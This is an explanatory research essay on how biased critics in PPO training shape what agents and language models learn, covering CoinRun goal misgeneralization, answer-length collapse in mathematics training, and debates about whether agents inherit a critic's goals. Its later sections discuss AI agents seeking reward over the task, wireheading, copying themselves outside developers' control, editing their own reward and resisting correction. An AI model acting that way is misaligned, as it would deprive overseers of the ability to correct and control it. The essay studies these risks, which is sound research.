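The result limits how long the critic's error about walls could have lasted, because any error was largely corrected when 2% of walls were bare. If some share of bare walls is large enough to mislead the actor but too small to correct the critic in time, it is probably below 2%. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares that small.

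### Later versions of CoinRun

Shah and colleagues reproduced the basic result with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory of earlier frames. They averaged results over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward hardly changed, so it must have been hitting coins by accident. This result for the actor agrees with the critic's result on images with and without a coin. Langosco and colleagues' own agents did slightly better, missing the coin less often than a policy that could not see it.

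A little variety in coin placement again prevented the problem. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. But V-MPO agents also learn a value network, and Shah and colleagues report no measurements of it for CoinRun. Their replication shows that the proxy is not specific to PPO, but it provides no evidence about the critic's role.

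Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know whether their standard agent, which got many coins, was aiming for them at all. A crude policy that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 points better, and they think this lead plausibly comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one test level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

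The researchers' remedy infers a new reward by comparing images from 50 unfamiliar levels with images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to getting the coin and getting to the right. A person chose the first by looking at sample images, and after training on it for 100,000 steps, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The result is hard to check because the method belongs to a company that employs some of the researchers, and they do not publish the algorithm. The new reward also retrains the whole agent, so the experiment does not show what the old critic contributed.

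*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses the same pair of training and test levels, and its agent also jumps over a coin in the middle and heads right. The paper studies how an agent could ask a supervisor for help in such situations, which takes some of the supervisor's time. It does not examine how the proxy arises.

### Choosing training levels by regret

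Moving the coin in 2% of levels is easy once someone has noticed the problem. A more general remedy would be to find levels that reveal a proxy goal without knowing the proxy in advance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* by using regret, the gap between an agent's return in a level and the best possible return there.

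They first prove why ordinary training can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy differs from pursuing the intended goal in only a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops a small distance ε short of the best average, so it may stop at such an agent if α is no larger than ε.

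The alternative is to train against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the true goal will then meet more and more levels that expose this, until it changes. The paper proves that if a policy's highest regret on any level is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is also within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels, however rare the levels that expose the problem were at the start. The basic proof assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels, that the reward is correct in them, and that the agent can observe the whole level.

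The researchers tested this in three gridworlds modelled on Langosco and colleagues' experiments, each with a mouse in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in one maze and on a dish in another, while the third maze has keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key mazes pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated it from the true goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped only slightly at smaller shares.

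The corner maze is more informative about critics than the original CoinRun because the agent kept pursuing the proxy despite many levels that contradicted it. Training ran for 200 million steps, in rounds of 256 parallel games of 128 steps each. If every game in a round had its own level, the agent met about 1.6 million levels. The agent still ended up heading for the corner when 1% of levels, or about 16,000, contradicted the proxy, so the critic had thousands of chances to learn that an empty corner is worth nothing. The critic may have kept overrating the corner and misleading the actor, or it may have been accurate while the actor had little to gain from learning the rarer cases. Measurements of the critic's estimates for empty corners during training could help separate these explanations, but the paper does not report any.

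Langosco and colleagues saw a similar persistence in their own maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region near the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Choosing levels by regret helped. At a share of 1% in the corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese. The strongest method stores high-regret levels, makes small edits to them, and calculates the best possible return for each level exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

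Outside a gridworld, the adversary usually has to estimate the best possible return because nobody can calculate it. In the key maze, the researchers based this estimate on the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. The levels that mattered had few chests, so agents seldom did well in them by chance, which made the estimates unreliable. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Regret also could not help when no training level distinguished the proxy from the goal, unless the edits could create such levels.

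Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network's predictions might improve the regret estimates, but this could reintroduce the critic's errors. Suppose the adversary looked for levels where the agent's return exceeds the critic's prediction. A critic that overrated empty corners would predict too high a return in the levels that expose the proxy, so the adversary would pass over them.

None of this later work isolates the critic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95 for every method, the same values as in CoinRun, and varied only the levels, from which the actor and critic both learn. A limited literature search found no replication of CoinRun that varies λ, or that replaces the critic while keeping the levels and reward the same.

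## Has a biased critic changed what language models learn to do?

Nobody seems to have rerun CoinRun changing only the critic, but language-model researchers have come close to doing so by accident. In 2025, a team at ByteDance used PPO to train a model to solve mathematics problems. Its answers got shorter and worse, although nothing in the reward favoured short answers. When the team trained the critic properly before the actor learned from it, the length of the model's answers no longer collapsed.

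### Text as a series of actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In PPO training, each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds a token to the text. The reward usually comes once, after the last token, when a program checks the answer or a reward model scores it. A reward model is a network trained, often on human judgements, to score complete answers. The discount γ is usually 1.

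The critic is typically a second network as large as the language model. After each token, it outputs a single number that estimates the reward the finished answer will get.

At λ = 0.95, a common default, the final reward's direct weight is about 0.006 from 100 tokens away and about 5 × 10⁻²³ from 1,000 tokens away. So when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"), nearly all the credit for its opening steps must come through the critic's estimates.

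### A model whose answers shrank

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on a few dozen examples to write out its reasoning before answering, then trained it with PPO, mostly on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and similar ones. A rule-based checker gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning.

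The model's test scores fell as soon as training began, and its answers became much shorter. The checker was unlikely to prefer any particular length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages. They plotted these against token position and found a strong correlation, with more inflated advantages for tokens nearer the start.

They traced this to the critic's starting weights. Engineers commonly initialize the critic as a copy of a reward model, because both networks read text and output a number. But a reward model learns to score only finished answers, at their final token, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. A critic should instead output the expected final reward at every token, which may be high after a good opening.

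Such a critic's estimates rise as the text gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Suppose they rise by 0.001 per token. Every TD error before the last is then +0.001, and at λ = 0.95 these errors add up to an unearned advantage of about +0.02. The sum effectively covers only the next few dozen tokens, so a steady rise would inflate the advantages of the 1st and 500th tokens of a long answer equally. The inflation would keep growing toward the start only if the estimates rose fastest there.

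Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking answers to this pattern in the advantages. The pattern alone is not quite enough, because if every possible next token got the same extra credit, none would gain on the others. The effective reward suggests the missing step. Suppose the model is partway through a problem. It can finish within ten tokens, with a 40% chance of being right, or reason for another 500 tokens, with a 60% chance. The true values of these options are −0.2 and +0.2. Suppose also that the critic rates all unfinished text at −0.8. At λ = 0.95, the two options score

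Finish now: 0.37 × (−0.8) + 0.63 × (−0.2) = −0.42
Keep reasoning: 1.00 × (−0.8) + 0.00 × (+0.2) = −0.80

A critic that underrates unfinished text makes short answers look better, so training favours finishing early, although more reasoning would earn more reward. Similarly, a critic that overrates every intermediate state makes long routes look better.

### Two faults and two fixes

Yuan and colleagues identify a second fault, which they call reward signal decay. PPO usually computes the critic's training targets with the same λ as the actor's advantages. At λ = 0.95, the target for an early token in a long answer contains almost none of the final reward and consists mostly of the critic's own later estimates, so the critic learns very slowly about the beginning of the answer, as in the fifty-step corridor.

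The initialization fault makes the critic underrate unfinished text. The decay fault doesn't itself favor longer or shorter text, but it keeps any error the critic already has from being corrected.

The researchers' method, VC-PPO, has a fix for each problem. Before the actor starts learning, they sample answers from a fixed policy and train the critic on complete returns until its predictions settle. During main training, they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets and keep a lower λ for the actor. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved per attempt at two context-length limits.

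| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | not tested |
| VC-PPO without separate λ's | 29.4 | not tested |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| GRPO (no learned critic) | 35.8 | 38.9 |

At the shorter limit, the score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. The paper's introduction describes an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but this compares a run at the shorter limit with one at the longer limit. With a pretrained critic, the researchers no longer saw the collapse in length.

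The second row has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run from another comparison in the paper, where the actor's λ and the critic's λ were both 1. (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.) If "without separate λ's" means that both were 1, the critic's targets had no decay in that run, and the 12.5-point gap measures the extra noise in the actor's updates.

In the other comparison, the critic's λ was fixed at 1, and the AIME score was 34.3 when the actor's λ was 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. At λ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a direct weight of only 0.00004, so the best actor got almost all the credit for its early tokens from the critic. It scored higher than the actor that learned from actual returns (λ = 1), so relying heavily on the critic did no visible harm once the critic was good.

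Yuan and colleagues also claim to show mathematically that an arbitrary critic adds no bias to the actor's update. But their derivation removes only the baseline. The bootstrapped estimates remain in the formula and can bias the update, as the collapse illustrates.

### What VAPO added

A larger team that included several of the same researchers developed the method further in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B model without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. They kept both earlier fixes and added five changes, one of which concerns how the actor uses the critic.

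This change makes the actor's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With their setting of α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer. A fixed λ either makes the credit for short answers too noisy or makes long answers depend too much on the critic.

The team then removed one change at a time. These are the average scores on the 2024 AIME problems:

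| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with none of the changes | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ's | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Removing any of the other four changes, which do not alter the critic, left scores between 46 and 55. DAPO, a leading method without a learned critic, scored 50. Three repeated runs of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61.

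These results suggest that the initialization bias drove the model toward short answers, while decay limited how much it could learn from long ones. In the run without pretraining, the critic still learned from complete returns, so its targets had no decay, but the model collapsed in the same way as under ordinary PPO. In the run without separate λ's, the pretrained critic started out well, but its targets suffered from decay. *VAPO* reports that this model could not make full use of long answers, but does not report a similar collapse.

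Correct targets did not rescue the run without pretraining, possibly because the actor changed before the critic corrected its estimates. Once a model has nearly stopped writing long answers, the critic gets little evidence that they are worth more than it estimated. This is the trap of the underrated state, though neither paper measured whether the critic's estimates for long answers ever recovered.

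Length-dependent λ did not make the actor independent of the critic either. For long answers, the reward's direct weight at the first token is about e^(−1/α), regardless of the exact length. With VAPO's α = 0.05, this weight is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so early tokens still got practically all their credit from the critic's estimates.

### A bias that steered the model

The collapse is good evidence that a critic's bias can change what a model learns to do. The reward did not favour short answers, and the model lost reward by giving them. Changing how the critic was prepared, while keeping the reward the same, prevented the collapse. The collapse was also more than slow learning, because the run without pretraining never scored above about 11, while the full method reached 60.

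The two papers share authors and an employer, so the second is not an independent replication. The graphs of token position show only a correlation. It is an inference that inflated advantages led to shorter answers, although the effect of pretraining supports it.

The case also differs from goal misgeneralization, because the model's failure was visible during training in its score and answer lengths. The critic was biased while the model was learning to give short answers, so the result does not show whether the model would have kept giving them after further training with an accurate critic.

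The damage may have spread beyond the training problems. The model trained with ordinary PPO also did worse than the VC-PPO model on GPQA (38.7 against 48.6) and on programming problems from Codeforces (7.3 against 11.4), though most of the training data were mathematical. But the scores do not show whether its answers to those questions were also short, and a general loss of reasoning skill would produce the same scores.

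### Learning without a critic

The simplest way to avoid a critic's errors is not to have one. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, became the best-known method of this kind after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced MLLM*, give the advantage of answer i as

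A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

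GRPO does not use a learned estimate of the value of unfinished text, so the bias that shortened the model's answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiments cannot arise. However, it gives every token in an answer the same credit. If a model reasons correctly for 2,000 tokens and makes a mistake in the last line, GRPO discourages the correct tokens as much as the mistake. The good steps also appear in successful answers, so over enough samples these errors in credit average out, adding noise but no bias.

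Dividing by the standard deviation adds a bias, because it gives more weight to problems that the model gets mostly right or mostly wrong. With sixteen answers per problem, a problem that the model solves once gets about twice the weight of one it solves eight times. The original GRPO also divides by the length of each answer, which favours long wrong answers over short ones. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. Even without a critic, a model can learn preferences that are not in its reward, because other parts of the algorithm can favour one length over another.

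Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, which is the number of answers or episodes behind each update. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so a biased method should lose ground as batches grow. In their model, the average similarity between an update from a batch of size B and the true gradient is approximately

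c / √(1 + ν/B).

Here ν measures the noise, and c is the similarity that remains when there is no noise left. A biased critic lowers c.

The results mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at the two smallest batch sizes. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic, but it only matched the versions that relied on their critics less. The researchers also measured c directly on a simulated running robot, using a reference gradient from about two million episodes. The updates that relied most on the critic moved further from the true gradient as training went on.

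This is direct evidence of critic bias in a working PPO agent, though the gradient measurements cover only simulated control tasks. They also don't show which behaviours the bias favoured. A lower c could mean a consistent push toward something like brevity, or just a worse gradient direction that favours no recognizable behaviour.

### Errors that remain in newer critics

A critic can be inaccurate even when it starts well and is trained on complete returns. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a model partway through its answers and had it finish each one 128 to 256 times. The share of correct endings estimates the true value at that point. These values often changed sharply when the model took a good or bad step, but the critic's estimates hardly changed.

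Part of the explanation is in the loss. When every token in an answer has the same target R, the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of v_t within the answer

Here v_t is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate over the answer. The second term penalizes changes in the estimate between consecutive tokens. Neighbouring tokens also share nearly all their preceding text, so training on each one repeats much the same update.

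Li and colleagues train the critic at only three or four widely spaced points in each answer. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.6 to 45.6, compared with 39.3 for GRPO. Answers also stayed shorter under ordinary PPO than with this method. Their analysis assumes λ = 1, where the critic's errors cannot bias the average update. Even a marked difference in length therefore need not come from a critic's bias, since a model that learns less well may not learn to reason at length.

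A critic can also learn a false lesson about length from its data. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.0% of their 35-billion-parameter model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct when training began, compared with 61.8% later in training. A critic that learned only from the early answers would likely associate great length with failure and underrate long answers once the model had improved. They instead pretrained the critic on answers from both weaker and stronger versions of the model. Its early predictions were more accurate than those of a comparison critic, and the actor ended up with a higher score for the same number of updates. The comparison critic gradually caught up as it learned from new answers, which fits the view that lag mainly slows learning. The two critics also had different amounts of pretraining data, so the mix of answers may not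 explain the whole difference.

### How widely researchers use critics now

Learned critics became less common in language-model training after R1. Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers "largely abandoned critics", and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes the change to the difficulty of training an accurate critic and the resources required. A full-sized critic roughly doubles the memory required for training. Shen and colleagues still describe critic-free methods as widely used and cite recent reports from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi.

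Several papers in 2026 have argued for bringing critics back. Shen and colleagues' method beat a modern version of GRPO on models with up to 397 billion parameters, though each update took 27% to 40% longer. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) concludes that a critic is "not an inherent weakness" of language-model training if its targets, inputs and output range fit together. Its method, using only one answer per prompt, matched or beat group-based methods on mathematics and on tasks graded with a rubric.

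Critics have a clearer advantage in long tasks where the model uses tools, such as repairing software or running commands on a computer. Each attempt takes a lot of computation, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in every group. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a critic so that the model can learn from each attempt as soon as it finishes. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, their 30-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of the problems, against 27.0% for an improved GRPO. They report that the method was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

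Wei and colleagues found a similar advantage for agents that work in a computer terminal. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, but the methods tied at 2,048. The researchers trained only once for each setting, so the exact batch size at which PPO loses its lead is uncertain.

Critics for these tasks still have to be trained carefully. *T1* (2026), which also trains terminal agents, measures a critic by its explained variance, where 1 is perfect and a critic that always outputs the same number gets 0. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, the critic's explained variance was −39 until the researchers doubled its learning rate, which raised it to +0.11. *EasyPPO* (2026) found that the way engineers treat answers that exceed the length limit can make critics unstable. It recommends leaving these answers out of the actor's updates but keeping them in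 the critic's training data.

These newer methods generally give the critic less influence over the actor than the PPO run that collapsed. *T1* sets λ to 1, so its critic is only a baseline. The methods of Shen and colleagues and Hou and colleagues make λ depend on length, as VAPO did, but with α = 1.5 instead of 0.05. The first token of a long answer then gets about 51% of its credit directly from the final reward. The rest comes from the critic's estimates, so the critic's errors can still bias the updates. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), no existing method trains a language model only by following the slope of a critic's estimates, as some robotics algorithms do.

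## Does a policy trained by a biased critic take on the critic's goal?

The language model whose answers shrank learned to be brief because its critic underrated unfinished text. This doesn't show that brevity is its goal, since it may only have learned to stop early on the kinds of problems it trained on. Researchers disagree about whether a bias in the updates usually becomes a goal in the trained agent.

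People disagree about this partly because they have different agents in mind. A PPO agent stops using its critic when training ends, while a planning agent may use its critic to evaluate every plan it considers.

### Turner's argument, applied to the critic

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about reward, but most of its reasoning also applies to critics. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doubts that training usually produces such an agent. His example is an agent that puts trash in a bin while a human presses a button to reward it. The reward leads to updates that strengthen the agent's tendencies to recognize trash, grab it and carry it to the bin. The agent may later learn that the button causes these updates, but this gives it no reason to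 seize the button, because no update has strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed.

In "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. This isn't true in general, so in November 2022 he changed the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In 2023 he added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods without planning, such as PPO.

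The same reasoning applies to the critic's estimates, which, like the reward, affect a PPO actor through its updates. When the critic overrates the dead end at the top of a ladder, the update makes climbing more likely at that fork, but it doesn't encode which feature of the dead end the critic responded to. The actor might learn to climb ladders, to go up wherever it can, or to turn left at forks that look like this one. Training reinforces all three rules equally, but they lead to different places in a new level, and perhaps none of them leads to what the critic would overrate there.

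Turner argues that even if training selects for whatever earns the most credit, it selects equally for everything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. An actor trained by a biased critic could likewise end up with habits that match neither the reward nor the critic.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagrees in the comments on Turner's essay. He argues that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that reward and the task almost always differ slightly. An AI trained on human feedback, for example, can nearly always do a little better by working out which action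 will get the highest rating.

Christiano's argument also supports the idea that actors inherit goals from critics. While a critic is biased, the policy with the highest effective reward gets the most credit, and that reward includes a bonus for whatever the critic overrates. A policy that could predict the critic's estimates would therefore have an advantage. But a critic is harder to adapt to than a reward function, because its estimates change with every batch, and a policy adapted to an earlier critic loses credit when they change. The argument is therefore most convincing for long-lasting errors that depend on something the actor can recognize.

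Byrnes replies to Christiano that exploration is incomplete. An agent that already pursues task completion and understands its situation may avoid the actions that would reveal how to get reward without completing the task, so training never strengthens them. But Byrnes would also soften Turner's claim to say only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. The same weaker conclusion seems right for critics. Turner's reasoning shows that an actor need not pursue what its critic overrates, but not that actors rarely do.

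Language models complicate Turner's argument, as he acknowledged in 2025. His original essay questioned why an agent early in training would have any thoughts about reward that updates could strengthen. He now says that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts, and that he had not understood that pretraining on text would make them possible. Training could likewise reinforce features that a critic overrates. The CoinRun agent had to learn its features from scratch, but a pretrained model already represents brevity, confidence and politeness, so a consistent bias toward one of them could strengthen an existing concept. Experiments would be needed to show whether this makes inheritance common in language models.

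### Information about value without a preference for it

PPO seems to give the actor little opportunity to adopt the critic's goal. The actor never receives the reward or the critic's estimate as an input, and a baseline or learned critic changes only how the program calculates updates to the actor's weights. On this view, the critic is part of the training procedure and affects the actor only through these updates.

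A common reply is that the critic is also part of the agent and learns from rewards directly, because its training targets include them. If the actor and critic share most of their weights, as they often do, the actor may in effect get all the information it needs about reward.

Sharing makes that information available, as it did in CoinRun. But to pursue high estimates, the agent also has to know which action would lead to a higher estimate than the current screen's. A planning agent can predict this, but a network that only reacts to the screen has to learn it from past updates. In CoinRun, those updates could teach it simply to press "right".

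Sharing weights is also less relevant to language models, whose critics are typically separate networks. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate actor's features revealed more about the return than shared features did, which suggests that an actor can acquire information about value without sharing weights. But an actor can have this information without pursuing value as a goal.

### When the critic judges plans

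In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026, Byrnes discusses a different kind of agent, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works somewhat like a human brain. One part of the system uses a learned model of the world to propose plans. A learned critic rates each plan, and the agent carries out the plans that get good ratings. Byrnes defines inner alignment as agreement between the critic's rating of a plan and the reward the plan would eventually bring. He treats a failure of inner alignment as goal misgeneralization.

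The critic's errors can affect what such an agent does without being passed on to an actor. The critic described earlier rates a banner without a key at 9 and a key without a banner at 1. In a new level with a banner alone on the left and a key alone on the right, a planning agent with this critic would go left. If it also knew how to make banners, it might make one, although no update had ever rewarded it for doing so. Knowing the critic isn't enough to predict what a PPO actor would do, because that depends on what the actor's own network learned.

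Looking further ahead makes an agent's choices less sensitive to the critic's errors, as raising λ does for its training. A planner commonly scores a plan by adding up the rewards it predicts for k steps and using the critic's estimate for the rest, much like the k-step estimate in training. In the earlier example with two fifty-step corridors, the critic rates every state at 0.2 on the route that ends in a reward of 1, and at 0.9 on the route that ends in nothing. An agent that looked ten steps ahead would compare 0.2 with 0.9 and choose the worthless route. If it looked fifty steps ahead and predicted the rewards correctly, it would compare 1 with 0 and choose the right one.

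This is one reason people disagree about whether AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining search with a learned value network, optimizes its reward. Some argue that it does, because a deep enough search reaches the end of the game, where the real result replaces the estimates. Others reply that in practice much of the program's strength comes from the learned estimates. Both sides are describing the same calculation at different values of k, the search depth. An agent with open-ended tasks in the real world may have no final position to search to, so its critic's generalization would matter more.

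Byrnes gives several reasons to expect this generalization to go wrong. Many different critics fit the same history of rewards. If an agent receives a penalty whenever someone catches it lying, its critic may learn to give low ratings to lying or only to getting caught. Credit can also go to the wrong cause. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim may become wary of Jessa. Most importantly, a capable agent thinks of plans unlike anything in its experience. The critic has to rate them by matching parts of each new plan to parts of old ones, so its ratings are least reliable for the agent's most inventive plans.

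The reward can correct a planner's critic only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late for some plans. Byrnes's 2025 post gives two examples, an agent that copies itself outside its developers' control and one that edits its own reward function. His chapter adds that a competent agent may have a motive to prevent corrections, because changing the critic would make it less likely to achieve its current goals. Early in training, the agent is too incompetent to interfere. Byrnes argues that it must acquire goals that lead it to accept correction before it becomes competent enough to do so. Otherwise, an error that further training would have removed could become permanent.

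A more accurate critic would not solve the whole problem. Byrnes describes a dilemma about wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal and sets it as high as possible. A critic that perfectly predicts the reward from every plan will rate wireheading very highly. If the critic's predictions are imperfect, the agent is misaligned by the definition above. Byrnes concludes that an update to the critic is better judged by whether it brings the critic's estimates closer to what the designers intended, even if they then predict reward less accurately.

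It is less clear that the critic would still determine a very capable agent's goals. The world model might become better than the critic at predicting which plans serve those goals, and the critic might then learn to rely on its predictions. The critic's output would still decide between plans, but the agent's goals would depend mainly on what the world model represented them to be. Examining the critic alone would then reveal little about them.

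Byrnes's account also doesn't directly describe today's language models. In his 2026 revision, he argues that their capabilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and that we can't extrapolate from them to brain-like AGI or to reinforcement learning agents more generally. So evidence from language models, such as the collapse in answer length, can do little to confirm or refute his argument about planners.

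### Does a planner seek out its critic's mistakes?

The more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that its critic badly overrates. Suppose every plan has a true value of 5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of 10 plans will be rated about 6.5 on average, and the highest-rated of 1,000 about 8.2, although their true value is still 5. In practice, plans differ in value, so a wider search also finds better ones. But if the critic greatly overrates a few strange plans, a wide search could be much more likely than a narrow one to select them.

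Turner argues in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that an agent's values direct its search for plans, and that the agent is not searching for whatever scores highest on those values. An agent that values learning, for example, looks for plans that lead to learning. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it will try to avoid plans that merely trick its sense of what counts as learning, because they would lead to less learning. Its values therefore don't have to rate every conceivable plan sensibly.

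This is a reasonable reply for an agent that can recognize when its own judgement is unreliable. It doesn't help a simple planner that carries out whichever plan the critic scores highest. It also doesn't remove a proxy goal the agent already has. An agent that values banners might take care not to be fooled by fake banners and still ignore the key.

### Who refuses the heroin?

People also learn from rewards, so some researchers look to human values for evidence about where a learned goal is located. Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain's dopamine system, suggests in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that a person's values may be much like a critic's estimates. When someone values freedom, their brain may be assigning a high expected reward to the concept. The direct evidence comes mostly from simple animal experiments. For example, if a red light always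 comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system gradually starts to respond to the light. Herd acknowledges that he is extrapolating from such results to abstract human values.

He is interested in the idea because a critic might give engineers a convenient way to change an agent's goals. They could prompt the agent to think about human flourishing, then increase the weights from the active concepts to the critic. This would change behaviour immediately only if the agent used the critic to make decisions. An ordinary PPO agent would behave the same as before unless training continued.

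A commenter on Herd's post objects that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but they don't prefer it. They say this fact about their values "is stored in the actor", as a result of everything the critic has reinforced during their life. If they became addicted and started to value heroin, the actor would store that too. The commenter compares the critic to a curriculum, because its signals lead the learner toward useful habits of mind, but the learner need not value whatever triggers the signals.

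Herd replies that he avoids heroin because he can foresee an addict's life, and his critic gives that outcome a very low value. If the consequences never occurred to him, he might act on the critic's estimate that heroin would feel wonderful. He agrees that people often act out of habit, without using the critic until afterwards, if at all. But the critic trained those habits, so he considers it in charge "minus generalization errors". Those errors are a large exception, since they are what would separate the actor's goals from the critic's. Herd thinks the actor and critic both store information about a person's values, and that the critic probably updates faster.

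This dispute is partly about what "critic" means. The commenter's "critic" includes the reward circuitry that would respond to the drug itself. Byrnes separates that circuitry from the learned critic, whose low rating of the drug leads the person to avoid it in his version of the example. In his 2025 post, Byrnes adds that some people go further and take disulfiram for alcoholism or naltrexone for opioid addiction, which he describes as editing one's reward function to agree with one's learned values. This is admirable in a recovering addict, but if an AI did the same, a programmer who relied on the reward function to control it would have reason to worry.

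Setting the reward circuitry aside, the question is whether a person refuses heroin out of habit or because they judge the outcome to be bad. Someone whose only protection was a habit of walking away from needles might accept the drug as an unfamiliar pill, even if they knew what was in it. Someone who judged addiction to be a terrible outcome would refuse it in any form. Most people would presumably refuse the pill, which supports Herd and Byrnes. But this does not show that the judgement comes from a separate critic, because a sufficiently capable actor could learn to predict and compare outcomes within its own network.

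### What would count as inheriting a goal

A critic's "goal" needs a careful definition, because a critic assigns high values to means as well as ends. In CoinRun, an accurate critic would rate standing beside the coin at about 10 and the finished episode at 0. An agent whose goal was to be in highly rated states would wait beside the coin forever. Training does not teach this, even with bootstrapping, because with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, waiting forever would earn about 9.8 in effective reward, while touching the coin immediately would earn 10.

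In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give a simple example of a reward function that slightly mixes people's means with their ends. The policy that maximizes this function performs poorly by the true reward. The paper is about misspecified rewards, not learned critics, but an agent that treated a critic's estimates as ends would make a similar mistake, even if every estimate was correct.

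A more useful question is whether the agent pursues the specific feature its critic overrated, such as a bare wall, a banner or a short answer. Suppose a critic overrated the dead ends at the top of ladders during training, and the trained agent still climbs ladders. The table compares three explanations for the climbing.

| Test | Habit in the actor | Goal in the actor | Goal held by a planner's critic |
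|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach the ladder only by an unfamiliar route | Climbs only if it happens to reach the ladder | Finds a way to the ladder | Finds a way to the ladder |
| Engineers remove the critic | Still climbs | Still seeks out ladders | Loses the preference |
| A rope leads to a similar dead end, which the critic also overrates but which gives no reward | No particular reason to climb the rope | Climbs the rope if the actor generalizes as the critic does | Climbs the rope |

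If an agent pursues something by new routes, that is good evidence that it has a goal, but it does not show where the goal came from. Shah and colleagues' agent steered around obstacles to follow its misleading partner, but no one has shown that a critic's error caused this. The test can also miss a goal if the agent is not capable enough to find a new route.

If an agent keeps a preference after its critic is removed, this is only weak evidence that the actor has taken on the critic's goal, because any trained PPO actor already acts without its critic. Removing the critic is more useful for locating a goal in an agent that plans with its critic. If the preference disappears, it was in the critic, and the actor had not inherited it. But removing the critic could also leave the agent unable to plan at all, so replacing it with one that has different preferences would be more informative.

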